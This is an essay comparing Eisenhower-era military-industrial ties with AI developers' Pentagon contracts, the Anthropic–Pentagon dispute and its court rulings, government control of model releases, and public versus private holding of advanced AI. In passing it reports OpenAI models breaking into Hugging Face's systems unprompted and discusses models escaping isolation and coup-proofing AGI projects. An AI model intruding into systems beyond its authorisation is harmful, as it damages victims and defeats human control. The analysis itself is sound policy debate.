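The political scientist Harold Lasswell (1941) had already described a more extreme outcome in *The Garrison State*, a world in which "specialists on violence" replaced businessmen as the most powerful group. He argued that in an age of bombing raids, everyone is in danger and the whole economy becomes part of the war effort, so officers would have to learn to run factories and shape public opinion. Legislatures would disappear, or meet briefly each year to approve what the leaders had decided. Lasswell presented this as a possibility that should help researchers choose what to study, not as a firm forecast.

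The sociologist C. Wright Mills argued in *The Power Elite* (1956) that generals, corporate executives and a few political leaders were making the big decisions in the United States together. In his account, a seemingly permanent threat of war gave the generals authority and the corporations military contracts, while Congress sank to the middle levels of power. He thought the three groups were often in tension and came together only where their interests coincided, and he didn't claim that a single class ruled.

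Lasswell's garrison state never arrived in the United States. Aaron Friedberg's *In the Shadow of the Garrison State* (2000) examines how the country raised money and soldiers for the Cold War and directed resources into weapons, military research and supporting industries. In each area, influential people wanted a more powerful central state than the one that emerged. Friedberg argues that they failed mainly because the separation of powers obstructed plans to centralise power and because many Americans, including some of the highest officials, sincerely believed in limiting the state.

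A rival explanation is that nuclear weapons made a large army unnecessary, so even a weak government could defend the country. Friedberg replies that several other strategies, all with serious supporters, would have demanded much more from society. The Soviet Union also had nuclear weapons but responded to them very differently. In a review of the book, Domin (2002) found the overall argument convincing.

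Friedberg's history answers Lasswell's fear of a garrison state better than it answers Eisenhower's concern about the arms industry. A government can leave its citizens fairly free and still buy too many missiles. The distrust of a strong state that helped prevent a garrison state also favoured private manufacturers over government arsenals, which strengthened the companies Eisenhower worried about.

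Advanced AI may also weaken some of the restraints. Lasswell expected even a military dictatorship to work hard at morale, because unhappy workers can easily sabotage an assembly line. A ruler whose weapons and factories ran on obedient AI would have less reason to keep people's morale up.

### The Pentagon's AI contracts

In July 2025, the Pentagon's AI office announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million (CDAO, 2025). *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) notes that the Pentagon didn't specify which missions the work would support.

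More details came out in September 2026, after a lawsuit under the Freedom of Information Act. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract records, many of them heavily redacted. The four developers agreed to build prototypes for uses that ranged from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting". The Pentagon could brief them on its missions, the threats it faced and its plans for AI. In return, they agreed to comment on its AI strategy and tell it what they expected from future models.

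In May 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to use their technology on classified networks. Anthropic wasn't one of them, because it had refused to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

These agreements make AI developers military suppliers. Whether the developers have the kind of influence Eisenhower feared depends on how that influence works, and the Cold War provides evidence on five mechanisms.

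### A shared interest in spending

During the Cold War, the armed forces wanted weapons, manufacturers wanted orders and members of Congress wanted jobs in their districts. All three gained from a larger military budget, but they didn't always get one. Military spending fell from about 9 percent of the American economy in 1960 to about 3 percent in 2000. In autumn 1993, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex* (2026), the Pentagon invited about two dozen defence executives to dinner and told them to prepare for catastrophic cuts, which the industry couldn't prevent.

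AI developers have much less to gain from military budgets than weapons makers do. $200 million would cover less than two days of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at its rate in the third quarter of 2026. Suppose a missile maker earns 70 percent of its revenue from the Pentagon and an AI company earns 2 percent. If the Pentagon cuts its purchases from both by 10 percent, the missile maker loses 7 percent of its revenue and the AI company loses 0.2 percent.

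The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists examined nine companies with a stake in military AI and found that the Pentagon had earmarked more than $5.8 billion for their work in the last fiscal year, less than 0.6 percent of its budget. The companies' spending on defence lobbying rose from about $650,000 to $7.7 million in a decade. They and their employees also increased their campaign contributions to the members of Congress who control Pentagon policy by about 60 percent between 2022 and 2024. The five largest weapons makers spend far more.

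Figures on defence lobbying probably leave out most of what AI developers want from the government. A company that spends tens of billions of dollars a year on compute may gain more from faster permits for data centres, or from the defeat of a strict safety law, than from any contract the Pentagon has offered so far. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argued in 2025 that talk of an AI arms race with China helps developers win government support and makes regulation look like a threat to national security. If so, developers and the government would share an interest in building AI quickly and with few restrictions, and military contracts would be a small part of that interest.

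### Estimates of the threat

In the mid-1950s, US Air Force intelligence expected the Soviet Union to build many hundreds of long-range bombers. Photographs from U-2 spy planes showed far fewer. After the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957, fears of a bomber gap gave way to fears of a missile gap. Some analysts expected the Soviet Union to deploy hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years, and John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in the 1960 election. By September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, US intelligence put the number of Soviet launchers at 10 to 25, fewer than the United States had.

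Self-interest contributed to these errors. The Air Force, which would operate any new American bombers and missiles, tended to give higher estimates than the Army or Navy. But Soviet leaders also boasted about their missiles, and analysts had little hard evidence at first. Eisenhower knew from the U-2 flights that some of the claims were doubtful, but couldn't say why without revealing the flights.

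AI developers now help to assess threats for the Pentagon. The 2025 contracts call for "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", in which the companies predict dangers from future models, including their own. Google was also to brief the Pentagon on how America's adversaries use AI. Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief scientist and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that this was a conflict of interest. Khlaaf argues that the companies have offered little evidence for their forecasts and have emphasised risks that suit them, such as an arms race or human extinction. Khlaaf thinks the public would do better to rely on independent assessments.

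If developers bend their forecasts to suit their interests, we would expect them to overstate the threats their products protect against and understate the threats their products cause. There is some evidence of both. Claude rated far more software flaws as serious than the software's maintainers did, and Anthropic's public account of how much AI was speeding up its research was more modest than its private one.

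But the developers didn't invent the threat of AI-assisted hacking. Outside tests confirmed that Mythos Preview was a real advance, and OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems unprompted. Khlaaf reasonably cites such break-ins as a reason not to trust the companies to design safeguards, but they are also evidence that loss of control is a real risk, even if warning about it also serves the companies' interests.

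Claims about Chinese AI are easier to check than claims about Soviet missiles were, since outsiders can test the open-weight models. But they can't test models that Chinese companies or the Chinese army haven't released. Even if tests reliably showed a gap of a few months between American and Chinese models, that wouldn't settle which policies to adopt. According to the AI Now Institute, opponents of regulation cited the supposed race to argue against a federal privacy law, a package of antitrust bills in 2022 and a bill on AI accountability. Those measures could have been worth passing even if the race is real.

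### People who work for both sides

Eisenhower's first defence secretary, Charles Wilson, came from General Motors, a major military supplier. An official who used to work for a supplier may favour it, and one who hopes to work there later has a reason to be lenient. Either may also understand the product better than a career civil servant. C. Wright Mills emphasised these connections but warned against inferring a policy only from the careers of the people who make it.

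The AI industry has many such connections. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, was an executive at Scale AI, which does military work. The under secretary of the Army used to work at Anduril, a maker of autonomous weapons. The Army has also sworn four technology executives into an innovation corps, two of whom had worked at OpenAI.

OpenAI's contract of February 2026 goes further by placing the company's engineers inside the armed forces to help staff use its system. They can work in the commands that direct military operations. This may prevent dangerous mistakes by users who don't understand the model, but it also means that some of the people advising the military on when to use the product work for the supplier.

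Employees of AI companies have resisted military work more openly than Eisenhower's account would suggest. In 2018, thousands of Google staff protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google didn't renew its contract. The protest changed who supplied the military for several years, but it didn't limit what the military could buy, because other companies took over the work. Maven is now a permanent programme, and in 2025 Google dropped its ban on using its AI for weapons.

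### Few suppliers

A prime contractor is a company that deals with the Pentagon directly and hires other firms for parts of the work. The number of prime contractors in American aerospace and defence has fallen from 51 to five since the 1990s, according to the Department of Defense's *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base* (2022). Acquisition Talk's *What’s missing from analysis of competition in the defense industry?* (2022) quotes the same report's figures for particular weapons:

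| | About three decades earlier | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Prime contractors | 51 | 5 |
| Suppliers of tactical missiles | 13 | 3 |
| Suppliers of fixed-wing aircraft | 8 | 3 |
| Suppliers of satellites | 8 | 4 |

The Pentagon's study found no significant correlation between consolidation and higher prices, according to JD Supra's *Report on the State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base*. That is evidence against the simplest complaint about the five, that their mergers raised prices, but it doesn't show that the Pentagon could manage without one of them. Boeing receives only 3.3 percent of US defence contracts, according to Kevin Frazier's *Avoiding a Military-AI Complex* (2024), but it is one of just three suppliers competing to launch national security satellites.

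The weapons industry became concentrated through mergers, while AI had few leading developers from the start because the work is expensive. Frazier, a law scholar, estimates that the resources needed to train a leading model grow perhaps 2.4 times a year. At that rate, if training a leading model costs $100 million today, training one in five years would cost about $8 billion.

The Pentagon presented its May 2026 agreements with eight companies as protection against "vendor lock", or dependence on one supplier. The companies were SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. But they aren't eight alternatives for the same job. SpaceX (which had absorbed xAI), OpenAI and Google were already on the 2025 list as developers of leading models. Most of the others mainly sell chips or cloud computing, and Reflection hadn't yet publicly released a model.

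Switching has also been difficult in practice. In October, *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) cited reports that the military was still struggling to remove Claude from critical systems. It also cited the Maven Smart System, which the military uses to select targets. Taxpayers funded its development, but the software company Palantir owns the platform and licenses it back to the military. An army that wanted to switch would need another model and another place to store its data.

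### Secrecy

Some secrecy in defence is unavoidable, but it weakens the remedy Eisenhower proposed, an "alert and knowledgeable citizenry". It also makes every other mechanism harder to detect, because outsiders can't compare prices, check threat estimates or see who advised whom.

The Pentagon increasingly buys technology through *other transaction* agreements, which the usual contracting rules don't cover. They are faster than ordinary contracts and help small companies that can't cope with the normal paperwork. Since 2016, a company with a successful prototype has been able to move to production without another competition. The number of agreements rose from about 1,700 in 2019 to 7,400 in 2024, when they were worth $18 billion. They don't appear in the main public database of government contracts, and the Pentagon's inspector general found that the department didn't know how many it had.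 Frank Kendall, a former head of Pentagon purchasing who encouraged such agreements in some cases, told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that they were also a perfect way to arrange sweetheart deals.

Congress has had trouble getting information about the AI contracts too. In a letter to the defence secretary in July, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained that the Pentagon had disclosed little about the May agreements except that they allow any "lawful operational use". The Pentagon had reported as evidence of success that more than 1.3 million staff had used AI tools, but that figure doesn't measure how often the tools were right. In Friedberg's account, Congress was central to restraining the Cold War state, but it can't play that role with AI contracts it hasn't seen.

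A dispute over one of OpenAI's contracts shows how little outsiders can establish about such deals. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reported that the records included a request for a model with "minimal refusal rates". The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and a government lawyer confirmed that the document was one, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. OpenAI and the Pentagon say it was a draft and that OpenAI rejected the clause. Even if they are right, the Pentagon wanted a model that seldom refused orders, and the public learned this only because someone apparently released the wrong file.

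Secrecy can also keep suppliers from knowing how their products are used. In the first days of the Iran war, an American strike killed 120 schoolchildren. When Bloomberg asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the military had used the company's tools in the strike, he said he didn't know. Under trusted access, the holder of a model can normally see what its users do, but it largely loses that safeguard on a classified network.

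### Who makes the comparison

Joe Biden warned of a "tech-industrial complex" in his own farewell address in January 2025. Two months earlier, Frazier had argued that Biden's administration was helping to build one, in a piece about its national security memorandum on AI, which promised faster purchasing and more use of leading models. Frazier expected this to entrench the few companies able to supply them, and wanted the government to buy from more developers, use only thoroughly tested models and seek de-escalation with China.

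The AI Now Institute puts more weight on the story of an AI race with China than on the contracts. It acknowledges that this story can also hurt companies. Fear of China brought American developers support, but it also led to export controls that cut Nvidia off from a large market.

Toh and Mullins see AI as the latest stage in a shift that began by the end of the 1970s, when the government started to give up its own ability to develop weapons and manage their purchase. Officials expected commercial competition to produce better technology at lower cost, but Toh and Mullins think it largely did not. They want the government to rebuild its expertise and keep control of the data used to train military AI, while still buying some commercial products.

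Frazier's main remedy is more competition, while Toh and Mullins blame faith in competition for much of the problem. The two remedies are partly compatible, because a buyer needs its own experts to judge bids. But they conflict over building AI. A government that made its own leading models would depend less on companies but would also have more of the power that Friedberg's anti-statists tried to deny it.

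Sharon Weinberger, editor-in-chief of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, is more interested in who will profit. A new generation of technology firms could become the next prime contractors, according to the summary of her interview, *The Pentagon-Silicon Complex and the Rise of the Neo-Primes* (Weinberger and Panter, 2026). The summary also says Silicon Valley's earlier split from the military had more to do with money than with ideology. If that is right, the industry's scruples will be a poor safeguard once military work pays well.

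### How AI companies differ from weapons makers

AI companies earn most of their money from civilian customers. The Pentagon is the only large American buyer of missiles and aircraft carriers, but a former purchasing official, Lauren Dailey, said that in Silicon Valley it was "not even an important minority buyer". AI companies are therefore less likely to press for military budgets, or for wars that would increase them. The government also has less control over them as a customer. In 1993, officials could reshape the weapons industry by announcing smaller budgets, but no cut in Pentagon purchases would do that to the leading AI developers. The government can still tell them what to do, as it did with the suspension in June 2026. The executive branch can issue an order like that on its own, whereas Congress has to approve a budget.

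AI companies' products also reach almost everyone. One company may supply the army, guard a hospital's network and answer a voter's questions about an election, while a missile maker has little contact with the public. This could give an AI company more ways to use its influence. However, civilians can test a public model and find faults that the military version may share, whereas no independent laboratory can buy a missile to test. This advantage is smaller if the military gets a version trained differently.

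A more worrying difference is that AI companies hold capabilities the state lacks. Private firms built most of America's missiles, but the government owned them and decided when to use them, and the manufacturer couldn't take them back after delivery. The Pentagon mostly rents AI, so the developer can change the model or withdraw it. The developer also knows more about the model than the Pentagon does, which is why the Pentagon asked developers to forecast the risks. The government eventually corrected its own errors about the missile gap with spy planes and satellites it controlled. It has testers for AI, but they depend heavily on developers for access to the strongest unreleased models.

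AI companies can also turn down government work more easily than weapons makers can, because they don't depend on the money. Google left Project Maven and Anthropic rejected the Pentagon's terms, and both stayed in business. Such refusals can protect the public from a government that wants to misuse AI, but they also let a private company limit what an elected government does.

A company's refusal achieves less when the Pentagon has more alternative suppliers. Suppose the Pentagon wants a system for an abusive purpose and each capable supplier independently has an 80 percent chance of refusing. With one supplier, the Pentagon has a 20 percent chance of getting the system. With four, the chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59 percent, and with eight it is 83 percent. Competition reduces the danger that one company will dictate terms to the state, but it also makes each company's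 ethical limits less effective. Warren cites a report that officials hoped the May agreements would push Anthropic to give up its limits. A limit that Congress wrote into law would bind the Pentagon whichever supplier it chose.

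## Whether governments or companies should hold advanced AI

Owning an AI model, deciding what people may use it for and blocking its release are separate powers that different parties can hold. Anthropic owned the Claude models on the Pentagon's classified networks in 2025, but it couldn't see what the military asked them. In June 2026, it owned two newer models that the US government had stopped it from offering.

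| Case | Owner | Who set the permitted uses | Who could block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude on military networks, 2025 | Anthropic | Anthropic and its military customers, by contract | The Pentagon, on its own networks |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Anthropic | Anthropic | The Commerce Department |
| A single government project | The government, perhaps with companies | The government | The government |

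A government can therefore control an AI company's models without nationalising the company, which may then have little say over them despite keeping full ownership.

### The case for public holders

David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute argues in Open Forum's *Gods and demons* that a democratic state exists to serve all its people and answers to them, while a company exists to sell products and earn returns for investors. The case for public control builds on this difference:

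1. Advanced AI will give its holder power over people who never agreed to it.
2. Those people can vote a government out or take it to court. They can't vote out a chief executive.
3. Democracies already reserve the lawful use of force for the state, and AI that can choose and kill targets should come under the same rules.
4. A state can protect a model better than a company can, because it can vet staff thoroughly and has spies who may learn of a planned theft.

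Wroe finds it defensible for now that companies build AI and the military decides how to use it, but he doubts that governments can remain just customers and occasional regulators once AI runs much of civil life. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also written that building human-level AI might be better as a government project, though OpenAI had just signed a Pentagon contract at the time.

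The claim that governments would keep advanced AI more secure than companies is only partly true, since the National Security Agency lost control of its hacking tool EternalBlue. A more serious problem is that elections and courts restrain a government only if it obeys the results and rulings. The police can act against a company that misuses its model, but they are a weaker check on a head of government who does so, because they work for that person.

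### The case for private holders

If companies hold the most advanced AI, it stays separate from the government's power to arrest people and command an army. Competition also restrains companies, because customers who distrust one developer can move to another. A company can refuse a government's request and explain why in public, which an official with a security clearance usually can't do.

However, the people most affected by an AI system are often not its customers. If an intelligence agency buys a surveillance system, the people it watches can't put pressure on the supplier by taking their business elsewhere. Competition may even hurt them, since the agency will prefer the supplier that asks the least about how the system will be used. Private ownership also does little to separate AI from the state's coercive power if the state can threaten the company's business.

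### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's military contracts had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare but allowed uses such as offensive hacking, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its staff. The Pentagon wanted a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

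Anthropic's chief executive explained the refusal on 26 February 2026 in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that current models were too unreliable for weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. He didn't rule out such weapons permanently, and had offered to help make the models more reliable. He also argued that surveillance law had not kept up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a picture of anyone's life.

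Cost used to limit this kind of surveillance. Suppose an analyst paid $60 an hour takes ten hours to compile a file on one person from purchased records. Files on 250 million adults would cost $150 billion. If AI can compile each file for ten cents, the total falls to $25 million without any change in the law.

The Pentagon's spokesman said the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, DW reported. The Pentagon and Anthropic may have meant different things by these terms. According to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026), Anthropic complained that the Pentagon's proposed compromise contained legal wording that would let the military disregard the safeguards at will.

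At a meeting on 24 February, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said no supplier would have a veto over the Pentagon. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a *supply chain risk*, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier as a danger to its systems, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei said these threats were contradictory because one treated Claude as a danger and the other treated it as essential. The remedies do conflict, since the Pentagon can't exclude a product and also force the company to supply it. But the worry behind them is consistent, because a supplier is most dangerous to a buyer who can't do without it.

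On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designation, dated 3 March, was narrower and concerned military procurement. On 4 March, Emil Michael, the Pentagon official negotiating with Amodei, emailed him that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

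Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In March, the federal court in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures. In April, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the designation under the other law, so contractors still couldn't use Claude in Pentagon work, as MeriTalk reported.

The California court ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim on 27 August. Judge Rita Lin found that the government had punished the company for criticising it, which violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The Pentagon's written case was a four-page memo warning that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The evidence showed that Anthropic could neither change Claude nor shut it down once it was running on military systems, and that the Pentagon tested each new model before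 using it. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Lin also noted that officials were working with Anthropic on Mythos, which is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage.

On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) holds that the Pentagon had ample reason to worry, because Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users, and a dispute about a military operation abroad had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work as needed. In the majority's view, the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions on AI regulation.

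The courts interpreted some of the same events very differently. Claude had refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Lin found that Anthropic had promptly helped fix the problem. The dispute about the military operation arose from an Anthropic executive's remark to a contractor. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the use of Claude in that operation.

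The wording of the laws explains part of the disagreement. The law in the California case concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, while the law in the Washington case covers "any person" who may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully controlling something, whatever the motive. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought Congress meant deliberate, deceptive subversion. She warned that on the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk just for being willing to enforce contract terms the Pentagon considers too strict. CCIA, a technology trade group, supported Anthropic in the case, but Henderson's objection doesn't depend on the group's interests.

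On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to grant the request because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are too few to support a confident prediction, and appeals courts reject most such requests. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November.

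### A supplier's limits and the military's promises

Michael's central argument, quoted by Toh and Mullins, is that the military's rules can't be "in the hands of one private company". Nobody elected Amodei, and if five suppliers each had their own list of forbidden uses, a commander would have to remember which model might refuse which task. Michael also said Anthropic had told the Pentagon it would have to phone the company for permission to make an exception. During an attack, a missile could hit before the call ended. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which backed the government in court, accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but objects to a supplier becoming part of military systems while keeping a veto over lawful operations.

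Anthropic's best argument is that "lawful" is a weak limit when the executive interprets the law itself, often in secret. A supplier that can't see how the military uses its model can't check whether the military is keeping its promises, and outsiders can't easily check either. A written prohibition at least gives officials a rule to cite if they receive a questionable order. In an interview published by The Singju Post (2026), Amodei wanted Congress to set these rules and didn't claim that companies should write them permanently.

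Both sides accepted that the Pentagon could buy from someone else, and other developers were willing to sell on its terms, which largely answers the worry about a private veto. The Pentagon also had a legitimate reason to go beyond ending its own contract, because contractors had built Claude into products they sold to the military. But Hegseth's announcement would have stopped a company that makes army boots from using Claude to answer customers' emails, a use unrelated to who sets military rules.

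### How the government gained a say over releases

Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity in early June 2026. It called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. A leaked earlier draft had allowed 90 days, according to *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*. Just Security points out that the order expressly creates no licensing requirement, and that the president couldn't lawfully create one unless a law passed by Congress authorized it.

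The government already had another way to block a model. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Americans lost access along with foreigners, although the Brennan Center describes the measure as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable. US export rules can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export even inside the United States, so a company that can't establish every user's nationality can comply only by cutting everyone off. Both models were available again on 1 July.

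Two weeks after the withdrawal, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-vetted organisations. OpenAI said this shouldn't become the long-term default but was the best way to work towards wider access, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026).

Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that the voluntary framework amounts to licensing in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached the same conclusion in June. A developer can legally ignore the framework, but it now knows that the government can withdraw a model after release. If skipping the early review earned a company $100 million by getting a model to market a month sooner, but raised the chance of a $2 billion suspension from 5 to 20 percent, the added risk would cost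 $300 million on average. A sensible company would therefore ask for approval even though no law requires it.

There is a good argument for letting a government block a release. A model that can attack hospitals endangers people who have no contract with its developer, and the developer loses money by delaying the release. Governments license medicines and aircraft for similar reasons, but those licensing systems have published criteria, and applicants can usually appeal. The Trump administration finalised its AI framework in August and did not make it public, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser, called the approvals "opaque" and "almost vibes-based", PYMNTS reported.

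The James Madison Institute worries that officials could hold up models to extract political concessions, and points out that Anthropic and OpenAI have submitted models for voluntary government testing since 2024. The Pentagon dispute makes this worry more credible, since a court found that the same administration had punished a developer for its opinions. The administration cited security as its reason for the June withdrawal, but without published criteria, a developer that receives such an order can't show that the government treated it differently from its competitors.

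### Allied governments

US allies have less say over American AI than either the companies or Washington. Emanuele Rossi of the Politeia Research Foundation argues that allies need predictable access to technology on which their shared security increasingly depends (summarised in Free Press Journal's *AI Power Concentrated In Private Firms Poses Strategic Challenge For Western Governments*). At the G7 summit in France in June, Altman held bilateral meetings with heads of government, as a head of state would, but the US government could restrict what OpenAI sold them. That month, it banned foreigners from using Fable, and the first users of GPT-5.6 were all American companies.

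A US ally that buys AI from both Anthropic and OpenAI is protected if one of them goes bankrupt, but an American export order can restrict both at once because both are under US jurisdiction.

A Chinese model would avoid this problem but bring others, including weaker performance. Rossi notes that the US government's testing centre put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models, while DeepSeek's own results put it level with systems released roughly two months earlier. An ally might accept a two-month gap in exchange for a model that Washington can't withdraw, but eight months would be much harder to accept, at least for defence against states that have the best models. Restrictions also have a downside for the United States, since RANE expects them to help Chinese developers sell abroad.

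### One Western project or several

Some people want to merge the leading Western developers into one government-backed project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. They often compare it to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson find it very unclear whether a merger would be a good idea, but tentatively guess that it would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power.

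The main argument for merging Western AI projects is that it would reduce competition between them. OpenAI's managers reportedly kept testing on schedule despite warnings about weak monitoring, and a developer without Western rivals would have less reason to do so. It is unclear whether China would slow down too. Hadshar and Davidson note that a merged project might get so far ahead that it could be more careful, or it might alarm China into accelerating. Hendrycks and colleagues expected China to sabotage a US attempt at monopoly.

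A merger would also give thieves fewer targets. If five developers each run an independent 5 percent risk of a leak, the chance of at least one leak is 22.6 percent, so a single project is worse on this count only if its own risk is higher than that. It could be, because the project would attract every hostile spy agency. A successful thief would also probably get a better model than any of the five could have built alone. Accidents are similar, since each additional project is another chance for somebody to build a system that nobody can control.

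It isn't clear whether a merger would speed up AI development. A merged project could pool its members' chips, and by Epoch AI's middle estimates for the end of 2025, the five largest American developers together had about 3.5 times as many as OpenAI alone. But a government project would probably be more bureaucratic, and fewer teams would try fewer ideas. Someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast to be safe might see the bureaucracy as a benefit.

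The main argument against merging is that it would concentrate power. Five companies can check one another's claims, hire one another's dissatisfied staff and offer customers an alternative. Whoever controlled a single project would control the only leading model in the West. Forethought advises governments to avoid centralisation unless they need it to reduce other dangers, and to "coup-proof" any project they create.

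Hadshar and Davidson's guess depends on separate companies being independent of the government, which was more plausible in 2024 than after June 2026. If one administration can decide which models reach the public and who gets them first, it may have much of the control with five companies that it would have with a merged project. Congress would at least approve the budget of a project it created, and courts could enforce the project's charter. These points narrow the difference between the two arrangements, though they don't make a merger safe.

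Several governments could also run a project together, an idea that Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores. No single head of government would command it, and allies would share in the decisions. It would be harder to set up, and each member would be another possible source of leaks.

### A safe project under a leader who ignores the courts

Suppose a merged project solves the technical problems. Nobody steals its model, and the model never escapes isolation and does exactly what its authorised operators ask. The head of government then orders it to compile files on judges and opposition politicians. A court forbids this, but the leader ignores the ruling.

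The measures that made the project safe now help the leader. Strong security keeps out journalists and rival laboratories as well as thieves, a reliable model carries out the order, and secrecy laws stop staff from talking about it. The public can still vote the leader out, but the next election may be three years away, and the files could help the leader win it. The main weakness in the case for governments holding advanced AI is that it relies on elections and courts to control the government, and the project would be most dangerous when those had already begun to fail.

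Private ownership of advanced AI guards against abuse by a political leader better than government ownership does, though by less than its supporters might hope. Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance was only a contract term, so it offers no protection against a leader who ignores the courts that enforce contracts. The leader could also threaten the company with export controls or turn to a more willing competitor.

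A leader's intentions are easier to notice when separate companies hold advanced AI. When the Pentagon wanted to remove the limits on surveillance, Americans found out because a private supplier refused and said so publicly. Inside a government project, the same disagreement would have been a classified conversation between an official and a superior who could dismiss the official. Publicity gives legislators, voters and soldiers time to react before the leader controls the system, although it can't stop a determined leader.

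A government project could reproduce some of this protection by requiring several people to approve new uses. Suppose three officials must all agree, and each would independently approve an unlawful order half the time. The order would then get through 12.5 percent of the time. But if each would also wrongly withhold approval in 5 percent of real emergencies, the project would fail to act in about 14 percent of them. Armed forces in particular would be reluctant to accept that failure rate.

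The approvals also need to be independent. A leader who can dismiss all three officials can replace them with loyalists and raise the chance of approval from 12.5 percent to nearly 100. Forethought acknowledges that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards while seizing power, but thinks that one person can't remove some of them, such as terms of use built into the technology. Such terms would protect the judges in this example only if the leader couldn't order the project's engineers to train a new model without those terms. At least one person who must approve new training would therefore have to answer to someone other than the leader, such as the legislature or, in an international project, another government.

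## Open release, rival holders and outside checks

There are alternatives to leaving advanced AI with a few companies or a government. Some people want to give it to nearly everyone, while others want more holders or stricter rules for existing ones. Each proposal affects the same four dangers: leaks to attackers, withdrawal of protection, shared faults and abuse by the holder.

### Open weights for everyone

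Mark Zuckerberg bases his case for wide distribution on a balance of power. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, published in August 2026, he argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win cases they deserved to lose, but the unfair advantage would disappear if everyone had one. Similarly, he expects that one person with superhuman hacking skills could break into almost any system, but if everyone had those skills, people would use them to secure every system. He believes the police and armed forces would keep an edge because they could run the same models on more computing power. He thinks the most dangerous outcome would be for leading laboratories to train powerful models and keep them for themselves.

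Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, can point to his company's response when OpenAI's models broke into its systems in July. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse. Commercial American models refused to help because the records contained working attack code, according to The Next Web's *American models broke into Hugging Face*. The company instead ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own computers, so the passwords and keys exposed in the attack never left its systems.

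This is good evidence that central access can fail defenders when they need it. Trusted access might have prevented the refusals if Hugging Face had already had it, but the company would still have had to send its secrets to a supplier. However, GLM-5.2 helped the victim because it helps anybody, and in a separate test it refused none of the offensive hacking tasks. It was also well behind the best closed models, so the case supports releasing models that are good enough for defence, not necessarily the strongest ones.

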